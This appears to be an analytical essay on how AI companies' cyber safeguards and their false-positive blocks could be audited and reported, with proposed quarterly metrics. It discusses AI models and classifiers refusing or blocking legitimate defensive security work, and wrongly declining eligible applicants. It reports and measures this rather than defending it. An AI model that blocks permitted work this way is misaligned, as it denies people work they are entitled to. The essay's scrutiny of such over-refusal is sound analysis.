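A random sample of blocked security requests will contain unreported flaws, clients' code and sometimes passwords. Large customers have already objected to AI companies keeping such material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company developed with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption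 keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

Letting the customer review its own warnings keeps the logs private but makes an outside audit harder, because Anthropic's staff may never read the cases that the customer clears. The customer could report only totals to Anthropic, such as 40 warnings, 33 false and two undecided. Because the customer has an interest in calling its own staff's work legitimate, an auditor with permission to visit could recheck a few cases on the customer's premises.

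Lone researchers and small firms don't have a cloud security team to run such a system, so reviewers would have to read their requests at the AI company. Software can first replace names, addresses and passwords with labels. The reviewers would then work on machines that they can't copy anything from, and the company would log every file they open. Reviewers should have no stake in a competing product or bounty claim, because a reviewer who hunts bug bounties could read about a flaw that a researcher hasn't reported yet and claim the reward.

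A language model can sort a larger sample without anyone reading it, an approach Anthropic used for Fable 5.1. The auditor still has to check the model's classifications against experts' on cases whose owners have agreed to a review. Users should also be able to keep confidential client work out of the sample. If many do, the sample will contain too little professional testing, so the auditor should report how many users opted out at each tier.

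### What the companies publish

The published figures mostly give percentage changes without the baseline. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Both statements can be true if correct blocks also fell by about 60%, or if nearly all the earlier blocks were wrong, but Anthropic doesn't say which is the case.

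Pogorelec reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% in Fable 5.2, biology blocks by about 40%, and all blocks by about 55%. If cyber and biology were the only two kinds, cyber made up roughly three-quarters of all blocks in Fable 5.1. The 60% drop doesn't show what share of defensive tasks is still blocked, which could be 20% if the starting rate was 50%, or 2% if it was 5%.

The one absolute figure from Fable 5's launch is that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, which counts correct and wrong blocks together. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls the safeguards a control that customers depend on but don't operate. A customer can count its own blocks, but can't tell whether other customers fare better.

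There is even less information about applications. Anthropic expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and to block some approved users' legitimate work, but gives no rate for either. It publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals, but does not separate out cyber cases or break the totals down by applicant type or country. OpenAI published completion rates for hard security requests when it launched its two tiers, but not approval or false-positive rates.

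Six figures, published every quarter, would fill most of these gaps:

| Figure | How to break it down |
|---|---|
| Share of legitimate security requests that the gate stopped | By tier, and by whether the model refused or the classifier blocked |
| Share of blocks that stopped legitimate requests | Plain errors and deliberate blocks, with the margin of error |
| Share of a fixed set of defensive tasks completed | By model and tier |
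| Applications received, and the share approved and still open after two days, a week and a month | By type of applicant and region |
| Appeals received and upheld | Blocks, rejections, withdrawals and bans |
| Approved accounts later removed for confirmed misuse | By tier and type of applicant |

The last figure guards against the opposite error, because a company could improve the other five by approving everyone and blocking nothing. Attackers would learn little from any of the six, since totals don't show which requests get through. Combining the figures for countries with only a few applicants would keep anyone from identifying those applicants.

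A company can also improve its figures by changing its rules, which accounted for part of Anthropic's September reduction. A company that changes a rule should run the old and new filters on the same sample of requests and have experts judge the results under both sets of rules. Readers could then see how much of the improvement came from permitting more work and how much from making fewer mistakes.
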